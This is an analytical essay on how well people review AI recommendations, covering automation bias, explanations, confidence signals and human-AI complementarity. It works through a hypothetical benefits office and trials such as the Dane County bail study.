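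Seeing the AI's answer first may help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Koshy, Olson and colleagues report a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who saw its answer first usually had a good answer to start from.

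Having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's output protects their own opinion, which helps only where that opinion is more likely to be right than the model's. The benefit therefore depends largely on how often the model is wrong. It also depends on whether reviewers have evidence to check the output against. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews swayed people most when they came first, and often had no effect once people had read the reviews. A reader can compare a summary with the text of a review, but a faint heart murmur gives a doctor much less evidence to compare with a model's output. A yes-or-no recommendation also looks the same whether the AI is slightly or wildly wrong.

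Readers also differ in how they respond to a model's output. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Some specialists are already suspicious of a machine's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second radiologist overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague.

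Benefit claims are more like the user reviews than the heart sounds, because a caseworker can point to evidence such as a payslip. It is therefore worth trying to have caseworkers judge each claim before they see the model's output. This would also give the office a running record of what its staff would have decided alone, and Schlicker and colleagues think it may help people keep their skills.

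### Why explanations can help or mislead

An explanation improves review only if it helps the reviewer discover that the advice is wrong. If the screen shows that the model flagged a claim because the stated income is lower than the income on the tax record, the caseworker can check this by opening two documents. But if it shows only that the claim resembles past cases of fraud, the caseworker has to redo the whole review to check the flag. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task.

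Even an explanation that is hard to check gives people a reason to agree with a prediction. In the skin experiment, a language model wrote reasons for whatever the image classifier had predicted. When the classifier mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for melanoma, the language model wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. It had started from the wrong answer and found features that fit, so its explanation was not an independent check on the classifier.

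The results for members of the public show the effect. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy after people saw the AI's output.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction and confidence only** | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **Heat map of the image** | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **Written explanation** | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanation still raised overall accuracy more than the bare prediction did, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8, because ten of every twelve predictions were right. At the rates in the table, the bare prediction would be the better display if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Only 47% of the benefits model's flags are correct, so caseworkers who reacted in the same way would do better with the bare flag.

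Physicians responded differently. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, but they had so few right answers to begin with that it could not have fallen much. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) that they did best with the prediction alone. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

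Specialists may get more from explanations because they can check them against the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

### Explanations a reviewer can correct

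A concept bottleneck model is designed to be easy to check. It first detects whether certain recognisable features are present, then makes its prediction from those features alone. A user who sees that the model failed to detect a bird's striped chest can correct that feature, and the prediction updates.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested these models on 705 people in total. In one, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, using features such as time pressure. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the model got eight of the ten right.

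| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76% | 73% |
| **Prediction only** | 81% | 79% |
| **Prediction and features** | 83% | 82% |
| **Prediction and features the user can change** | 83% | 83% |

Every kind of support beat working alone in the email study, but only the versions that showed features did so significantly in the bird study. Showing the features did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study compared with showing the prediction alone.

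Listing the features did, however, help people resist wrong advice, whereas the written explanations in the skin experiment did the opposite. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the features but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction. This 13-point gain added less than three points to overall accuracy because only a fifth of the predictions were wrong.

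The interactive version worked as intended for the people who used it. When classifying birds, users changed 33% of the features that the model had detected incorrectly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one feature and 79% when they changed none. But about a third of the people who could change features never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy with the interactive version rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the prediction alone.

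That comparison is less reliable because it undoes the random assignment. People who correct a model may also examine the birds more carefully. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference in the email task. This only partly answers the objection, because careful people might gain more from examining a bird's chest than from considering whether an email has an "operational tone". An office cannot deploy a screen only to its most motivated caseworkers, so it should count everyone who receives the screen.

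Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help most when people find the task difficult, the features are clear-cut and users interact with them.

### Confidence signals, warnings and training

Displaying a confidence level that varies from case to case can direct attention to doubtful cases, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. The 96% accuracy figure in the heart-sound experiment may have made participants less willing to trust their own judgment.

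Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, combined both kinds of information. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

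The light showed three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

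The light showed physicians how three models had assessed the advice, so it may have worked by identifying the planted errors, and "nudge" may be the wrong word for it. The checking models might repeat a real mistake in the advice, especially as one of them was GPT-5.1 itself, and a green light on wrong advice could make matters worse. The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so they do not show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice or made better use of the right advice.

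The evidence on training is weaker still. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that trained physicians whose advice contained errors scored 14 points lower than those who received error-free advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on those who didn't consult it, the gap among those who did was about 20 points. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group. To find out, researchers would need to assign training at random and test everyone on both correct and incorrect advice.

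### How to test a design change

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a test should measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time. With richer interfaces, participants followed right advice more often, but for each percentage point of that increase, their rate of rejecting wrong advice fell by 0.88 points. This is nearly what would happen if they had simply agreed with all advice more often. Accuracy still rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If half the advice had been wrong, the same change would have barely raised accuracy.

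Suppose the benefits office tests two new screens on its 170 flagged claims and assigns comparable caseworkers to each screen at random. One screen adds a written explanation for each flag, and the other puts the stated income next to the tax record. The results might be as follows.

| | Present screen | Written explanation | Records side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct flags confirmed (of 80)** | 72 | 76 | 72 |
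| **False flags rejected (of 90)** | 54 | 45 | 63 |
| **Harm in units** | 52 | 53 | 43 |
| **Minutes per file** | 10 | 11 | 13 |

With a cost ratio of 2, the written explanation prevents 8 units of harm on correct flags but adds 9 on false ones. It would have looked like the best of the three if the test had included only correct flags.

Showing the records side by side prevents nine wrongful suspensions. It also adds three minutes per file, or 8.5 hours for the batch, which is just under an hour for each suspension prevented. In that hour, staff using the present screen could open about six unflagged files instead. Since only 2.4% of those contain an error, this would prevent less than a third of a unit of harm on average, while preventing a suspension avoids one unit. The new screen is therefore a better use of the time, provided the office allows the extra minutes. If managers still expect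 a file every ten minutes, caseworkers may stop comparing the records, so the office should run the test at the pace it will require in practice.

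## Comparing the person, the model and the two together

A better screen may help caseworkers reject more false flags, but the office still has to decide whether they should review flags at all. It could let the model suspend payments by itself, or drop the model and have caseworkers check every claim. To choose, the office needs results for each arrangement on the same claims.

### Four ways to screen 1,000 claims

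Suppose the office tries four arrangements on its 1,000 claims, 100 of which contain a serious error. Under full automation, every flag leads to a suspension, so nobody corrects the model's 90 false flags or 20 misses. In careful review, caseworkers reject two thirds of the false flags but also a tenth of the correct ones. In cursory review, they reject only a tenth of the false flags and a single correct one. In the fourth arrangement, caseworkers screen all 1,000 claims without the model.

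| | False positives | Missed errors | Wrong decisions | Harm at a cost ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full automation** | 90 | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| **Careful review** | 30 | 28 | 58 | 86 |
| **Cursory review** | 81 | 21 | 102 | 123 |
| **Unaided caseworkers** | 72 | 30 | 102 | 132 |

These totals include the 20 erroneous claims that the model never flags, which the earlier tests on flagged claims left out.

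The model alone and the unaided caseworkers cause almost the same amount of harm, while careful review causes a third less than either. Compared with full automation, careful review removes 44 units of harm and cursory review only 7, although the office could truthfully describe both as human review.

The ranking depends on *R*, the harm of a missed error divided by the harm of a wrongful suspension. Compared with full automation, careful review prevents 60 wrongful suspensions but adds 8 missed errors, so it is better only when 8*R* is less than 60, or *R* is below 7.5. When *R* is 10, careful review causes 310 units of harm and full automation causes 290.

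The same calculation works for any office that reviews only flagged cases. The share of false flags that reviewers reject is their catch rate. If the model makes *F* false flags and *T* correct ones, and reviewers have a catch rate of *c* and wrongly dismiss a share *d* of the correct flags, review beats full automation when

*R* < *cF* / (*dT*).

The break-even ratio is therefore the number of false flags that reviewers reject divided by the number of correct flags they dismiss. For cursory review it is 9/1 = 9, higher than for careful review. When a missed error is very harmful, reviewers who rarely dismiss a flag do the least damage. But a high break-even ratio does not mean that review achieves much. If a missed error is 8 times as bad as a false flag, cursory review beats full automation by only one unit.

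Even deciding whether the person or the model is better alone requires knowing how harmful a missed error is compared with a false positive. Unaided caseworkers make 18 fewer false positives than the model but miss 10 more errors, so they do less harm than the model if a missed error is less than 1.8 times as harmful as a false positive, and more harm if it is over 1.8 times as harmful.

The totals also leave out staff time. At ten minutes per file, carefully reviewing 170 flags takes about 28 hours and prevents about 1.6 units of harm per hour. Screening all 1,000 claims without the model would take 167 hours and, at a cost ratio of 2, would do slightly more harm than letting the model decide.

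*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated the checks that staff can make before a case's first payment in the main US food-benefit programme. A risk model identifies which cases to open but not where the mistake is, so the simulation allowed ten minutes for each part of a case that staff searched. It allowed only five minutes to check each flag from an AI system that pointed to a specific discrepancy. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. The simulation assumed that 80% of the AI system's flags would be correct, compared with 47% in the benefits office, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would work that well. It would also miss income that the applicant never disclosed. But the cost advantage held under a wide range of assumptions, and it suggests that an office should compare models partly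 by how long their flags take to check.

### Two standards of success

A model can help the person using it without making the pair better than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" for a pair that does better than the person alone. Complementary performance, which they call "synergy", requires the pair to do better than either the person or the model alone.

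The right standard depends on whether the law allows the office to automate the decision. If a person must decide, giving them the model is justified if they decide better with it than without it. If automation is allowed and the model does better alone than with the person, keeping the person involved needs some other justification, such as accountability.

At a cost ratio of 2, careful review and cursory review in the benefits office each meet both standards. Cursory review causes 123 units of harm, against 130 and 132 for the two standards, even though its caseworkers accept nine in ten false flags. Complementary performance therefore doesn't prove that the review is thorough. At a ratio of 10, careful review still causes less harm than unaided caseworkers (310 units against 372), but more than full automation. If a study reports false positives and misses for every arrangement, readers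 with a different cost ratio can redo the comparison.

### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

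On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the cases, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these are mostly tests of decision support.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair performed well below the AI alone (*g* = −0.54) but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.74).

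In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible for the hotel reviews, where people did little better than guessing and so had little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. But skill was not assigned at random and the tasks differed in other ways, so something else may explain the results.

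The average is a poor forecast for any particular office because results varied greatly between experiments. Part of the shortfall may be statistical, because the standard is the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck. The results also cover only the outcomes that researchers measured, mostly in experiments set up for the purpose.

An update to the 2024 analysis found the same pattern with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone and so could not have detected a loss compared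 with automation. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it is less relevant than the 2024 analysis to a benefits score. It found better results, by both standards, where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the case for dividing the work, but the comparison was between studies that also differed in many other ways.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

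Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded how each of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had set up its task. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants found out which answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers.

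Compared with the better of the person or the model alone, pairs had a *g* of −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. The 95% credible interval for the difference (−0.01 to 0.69) just included zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with a *g* of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. The estimate of 0.30 came from only 24 results, and the true value could plausibly be below zero.

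Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes and learn how reliable the AI is. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so something else about the studies that gave it might explain why explanations helped more in them. Caseworkers get too little feedback in their ordinary work to learn how reliable the AI is, but the benefits office could easily test whether feedback helps by having new caseworkers practise on closed claims and telling them the right answer after each one.

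### A stronger AI and a small gain

A recent experiment found that people reviewing an AI's recommendations did no worse than the AI alone, even though the AI was better than people working without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. The court can then rule for the creditor by default, but only if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that checked seven of these requirements and supported each recommendation with quotations or tables from the case file.

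Sixty-six law students were trained and randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, and each received 12 cases. Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93% and students with the assistant 94%. Students with the assistant also took 26% less time on the average requirement.

Students working with the assistant did better than both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Their lead over the assistant on those six was one to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the 2024 meta-analysis, one would expect them to do worse than the assistant alone, because the assistant beat unaided students on every requirement. The study is good evidence of augmentation, but for complementary performance it shows only that the students did not make the assistant's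 results worse.

The students had up to ten minutes per case, while Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys have about four. The students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations and made errors they would probably have avoided alone, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The quotations presumably helped, because a student could compare a quoted payment date with the original document. The study provides little evidence about the most serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved one that should have blocked the judgment altogether. Students with the assistant rejected 9 of these and students without it rejected 8.

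Citations do not always help people reject wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 71% to 83% with a language model. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Perhaps the citations impressed them but were harder to check than a date on a form.

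People may also contribute through conversation with the model. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models. People alone were right 56% of the time. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with a small Llama model, which scored 39% alone, raised it by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

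Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. People with advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The two data sets involved different people and tasks, so the contrast does not prove that dialogue caused the difference. But a score beside a benefit claim is fixed advice, so the office's caseworkers will probably behave more like the people in the older experiment.

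### Why the errors have to differ

A second reader adds safety only if they don't fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues about doctors and language models. Suppose a caseworker and a model each decide 80 of 100 claims correctly. If they are wrong about the same 20, they never disagree, so nothing alerts the caseworker to the errors. If they are wrong about different claims, they disagree on 40, and in each of those one of them is right.

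When the caseworker and the model make different errors, the model's advice can improve the caseworker's decisions, but only if the caseworker can tell which disagreements the model has right. A caseworker who settled the 40 disagreements by tossing a coin would get about 20 of them right and end up with about 80 correct decisions, no better than before.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. The condition assumes that the person always keeps an answer that the model agrees with. The pair then beats the model alone only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. It beats the person alone only if the person's switches to the model's answer are right more often than wrong. When both hold, performance is complementary. The break-even ratio in the benefits office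 comes from the same comparison of right and wrong overrides, with each wrong override weighted by the cost ratio.

In seven sets of clinical data, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were better than both the clinicians' initial diagnoses and the AI's answers in only three of the seven sets.

| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
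| **Overrides: right / wrong** | 202 / 238 | 954 / 251 |
| **Switches to the AI's answer: right / wrong** | 46 / 21 | 827 / 540 |
| **Clinicians alone** | 76% | 77% |
| **AI alone** | 80% | 73% |
| **Together** | 77% | 80% |

In both studies, clinicians gained from switching to the AI's answer. But the knee radiologists' overrides were wrong more often than right, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.

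The AI was slightly weaker than the clinicians in the three data sets with complementary performance and stronger in the four without it. In those four, the clinicians corrected the AI readily, and their larger fault was under-reliance. Campagner and colleagues, who call the pattern a "dominance trap", suggest instead that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their data, the knee radiologists kept their first answer in 440 of 507 disagreements with the AI, including 202 of the 223 in which they had been right. They fell short of the AI because they also kept 238 wrong answers after seeing the correct one. In the other three of those data sets, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 74% of disagreements.

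### Why no fixed rule is safe

If people are bad at settling disagreements with the model, the office might replace their judgement with a fixed rule, such as following whichever of the person and the model is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any rule that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other can be less accurate than either alone, even if every probability is perfectly calibrated.

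One theorem covers two or more agents, human or machine, who each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into an answer. If the rule must never be less accurate than the least accurate agent in any situation, it has to follow the same agent every time, except when another agent is completely certain or when there are ties at 50%. A rule that combines the agents' views in any other way will be less accurate than all of them in some situations.

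A small example, adapted from the proof, shows how this can happen with 24 claims.

| Claims | Model's probability of an error | Caseworker's probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| **3 erroneous** | 60% | 30% |
| **2 sound** | 60% | 0% |
| **7 sound** | 0% | 30% |
| **3 erroneous** | 30% | 60% |
| **2 sound** | 0% | 60% |
| **7 sound** | 30% | 0% |

The model and the caseworker are both perfectly calibrated. The model gives five claims a 60% chance of containing an error, and three of them do. It gives another ten a 30% chance, and three of those do. The same is true of the caseworker. Using either one's estimates alone to suspend claims above 50% results in five mistakes, with two sound claims suspended and three errors missed.

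If the office follows whichever probability is further from 50%, it uses 30% rather than 60% on the six erroneous claims, so it pays all six and makes six mistakes. Averaging the two probabilities gives 45% and leads to the same six mistakes. Both rules do worse than either the model or the caseworker alone.

The rules fail because calibration describes each agent's estimates separately. The caseworker's 30% is accurate over all ten claims that receive it, but every one of those claims for which the model's estimate is 60% is erroneous. An office that had recorded both estimates and the outcomes would notice this and could get all 24 claims right. Learning to defer uses such joint records, as did the office that adjusted its displayed scores to caseworkers' views after a phone call.

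Combining opinions can also work without joint records if the agents' errors are independent, which is why a jury's majority vote can be more accurate than any single juror. Caseworkers and models usually read much of the same file, so an office cannot assume that their errors are independent.

The theorem shows that bad situations exist for every such rule, not that they are common. It also measures success by accuracy rather than by harm. Its exception for certainty suggests that a reviewer can play a modest but safe role by letting the model decide and overturning only obvious errors. This standard is strict because, as Peng and colleagues point out, even an agent who is 95% sure may be badly wrong in the cases where the other agent disagrees.

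### The most accurate model may not be the best partner

Improving a model's overall accuracy may not help the person it advises, because people don't use all of a model's output equally. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) analyses a person who either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and does the work alone. The person accepts when the model is confident enough, so the model's accuracy matters only in those cases.

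Suppose a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. A caseworker who does the full work is always right but loses half a point for the effort. Accepting the model's answer without doing that work scores higher on average only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

One model is 95% sure of its answer on 40 claims out of 100 and 70% sure on the other 60. If it is calibrated, it gets 80 right. The caseworker accepts its answers on the first 40 claims and works through the other 60herself, for a total value of 66 units. A rival model is 95% sure on 60 claims and guesses on the other 40, so it gets only 77 right. But it is more useful to the caseworker, who can accept 60 of its answers and has to work through only 40 claims, for a total value of 74 units.

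Bansal and colleagues tried to train models for this purpose. The new models usually scored higher on a measure of value based on their stated probabilities, but when the researchers counted right and wrong decisions instead, the value fell on all four real data sets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The argument holds for a person who behaves as the analysis assumes, but these experiments give no reason to sacrifice accuracy. An office choosing between models should test each one with its own caseworkers.

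### When the model overtakes its reviewers

As models improve, it becomes harder for a person working with a model to beat the model alone. In a test on rare diseases reported in *RareLens* (2026), a model alone handled 21.3% of cases successfully from beginning to end, physicians with its help 10.0%, and unaided physicians 0.8%. The model's help raised the physicians' success rate about twelvefold, but they still succeeded less than half as often as the model alone. In randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients than those without it, but not clearly higher than GPT-4 alone.

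The benefits office would have the same problem if it bought a better model that still made 80 correct flags but only 30 false ones. Careful caseworkers who kept their old habits would reject 20 false flags and 8 correct ones. The break-even ratio would fall from 7.5 to 2.5. At a ratio of 2, review would prevent 4 units of harm instead of 44, and the caseworkers would still have to read 110 files.

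The remaining false flags may also be harder to recognise. A better model no longer makes the crude mistakes that caseworkers used to catch, so its errors are more likely to fool a person too. If caseworkers catch only 3 of the 30 false flags, 27 sound claims will still be suspended, compared with 30 under the old model. The office would have cut false flags by two thirds but wrongful suspensions by only a tenth. If the caseworkers also kept dismissing 8 correct flags, the total harm would be 83 units, compared with 70 under full automation with the new model.

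In practice the catch rate may fall much less steeply. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* measured it for four commercial face recognition algorithms, using 801 untrained volunteers. Each judged 12 pairs of faces chosen with one algorithm. Nine pairs showed different people whom the algorithm would match at some security setting, and three showed the same person. The volunteers did not know the algorithm's decisions, so their results reflect how alike the faces looked and exclude automation bias.

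Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest security setting and 21% at the highest, so the share they caught fell from about 91.5% to 79%. The share they missed more than doubled, which the paper's discussion incorrectly describes as detection falling by more than half. Reviewers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms.

The stricter setting still let far fewer false matches through, even though reviewers missed a larger share of them. Out of a million comparisons between different people, about 900 would fall in the study's lowest band of false matches and 9 in its highest. If reviewers missed 8.5% of the 900 and 21% of the 9, about 77 errors would remain in the lowest band and 2 in the highest. Even if reviewers missed all 9, far fewer errors would remain than the 77 in the lowest band.

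Reviewers' errors on correct matches are a greater concern. They recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. If a checkpoint's system reported 1,000 matches, of which 10 were false, reviewers performing at the study's rates would stop 8 or 9 impostors and turn away more than 300 people whom the system had identified correctly. The number wrongly turned away would probably be lower in practice, because the study used the genuine pairs with the lowest similarity scores and counted "not sure" as a rejection. But as a system becomes more accurate, a larger share of the cases that reach reviewers are already correct, and unnecessary overrides can do more damage. An office that tests its reviewers only on the model's mistakes will not detect these wrongful rejections.

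## Measuring the effect on real decisions

Most of the experiments described so far used cases whose right answers the researchers already knew. A court or benefits office does not know the right answer when it decides a case, and its staff may ignore the model. To learn whether a model improves real decisions, an evaluator has to compare real cases that people decided with and without the model's output.

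### Showing the output in randomly chosen cases

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) propose a trial that randomizes whether the decision-maker sees the model's recommendation in each case. A person decides every case in both groups, so a court or agency can run the trial even where the law rules out full automation. The main difficulty is selective labels, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes are observed. A court, for example, never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

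The benefits office could have the same difficulty. Suppose it randomly splits 2,000 claims into two groups of 1,000. Caseworkers screen one group without the model and carefully review the model's flags in the other. The office later audits every claim it paid, but it cannot determine whether the suspended claims were valid because many claimants give up and withdraw.

| | Without the model | With the model | Change |
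|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid, sound** | 828 | 870 | +42 |
| **Paid, serious error** | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| **Suspended, truth unknown** | 142 | 102 | −40 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so they should contain the same number of sound claims. Caseworkers with the model paid 42 more of them, so they must have wrongly suspended 42 fewer. In symbols, every sound claim is either a true negative (TN), which the office pays, or a false positive (FP), which it suspends. With 1 for the group with the model and 0 for the group without it,

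FP₁ + TN₁ = FP₀ + TN₀, and therefore FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀).

One line of the published derivation has this sign the wrong way round, but the theorem that follows is correct. The office can count missed errors (FN) directly, because it paid those claims. With the cost ratio *R*,

change in harm = *R* × (FN₁ − FN₀) − (TN₁ − TN₀).

At a cost ratio of 2, this is 2 × (−2) − 42 = −46 units, the same as the fall from 132 to 86 when the office knew every answer. The office still does not know either total. Caseworkers with the model may have wrongly suspended anywhere from 0 to 100 claims, and caseworkers without it wrongly suspended 42 more than that. The office also cannot calculate a false positive rate, because it does not know how many claims were sound.

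Two conditions have to hold besides random assignment. Seeing the output must affect the outcome only by changing the decision. This condition would fail if a judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result. Showing the output in one case must also not affect the decision in another. A caseworker who sees flags on half the claims may learn which kinds of claims the model flags and apply that to the rest, which would hide part of the model's effect.

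The method needs no assumption about how people decide, so it works even when reviewers use private knowledge that never reaches the records.

### Why the model alone usually gets only a range

The model doesn't decide any claim in this trial on its own, but the office can work out what it would have decided for each one. Suppose that, of the claims caseworkers screened without the model, it would have suspended 70 that they paid and paid 42 that they suspended.

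The audits show that 22 of the 70 contained an error and 48 were sound. Following the model on these would have caught the 22 errors but added 48 wrongful suspensions, increasing harm by a net 4 units. It is unknown whether the other 42 contained errors. If all of them did, paying them would add 84 units of harm, and if none did, it would remove 42. Full automation could therefore cause anywhere from 38 fewer units of harm than the caseworkers to 88 more.

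The second group of claims can narrow this range. In that group, every claim the model did not flag was paid, so the audits cover everything that full automation would have paid. The range shrinks to a single figure, 2 units less harm than unaided caseworkers. This works only because the caseworkers never see an unflagged claim. Where reviewers can also override a recommendation to do nothing, as judges can, some outcomes remain unknown in both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest range that the data allow in such cases, and it is narrower when people agree with the model more often.

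The same method can test any rule that uses the recorded facts, including one that nobody had written when the trial took place.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The tool uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

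The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts.

| | Tool's output hidden | Tool's output shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge and tool both chose a signature bond** | 510 | 543 |
| **Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail** | 195 | 162 |
| **Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond** | 89 | 70 |
| **Judge and tool both chose cash bail** | 149 | 173 |
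| **Total** | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when they could not see its output and in 75.5% when they could, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). They set cash bail about equally often in the two groups of cases (25% and 26%), so the tool mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

These changes did not make the decisions measurably better. For new crimes, the published version finds no significant change in the misclassification rate, in unnecessary cash bail or in releases followed by a new crime. The preprint also finds no significant changes for missed court dates or new violent crimes.

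If the tool changed about 6 decisions in 100 and two thirds of those changes were right, the misclassification rate would fall by only 2 percentage points, which a trial of this size would probably miss. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. The best rule they found for when to show judges the tool's output was to show it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, which would cut the misclassification rate by about one percentage point.

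Letting the tool decide alone would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants. Despite the uncertainty about outcomes, the data show that this would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. It is less clear whether the tool would have made more mistakes overall. In the preprint, its misclassification rate was significantly higher than the judges' for new violent crimes. For new crimes of any kind, the published version shows a clear advantage for the judges only if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The data did not clearly favour the tool whether such a release was considered 0.01 times as bad as unnecessary cash bail, 100 times as bad, or anything in between.

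Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts. Newer language models have long since surpassed it, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

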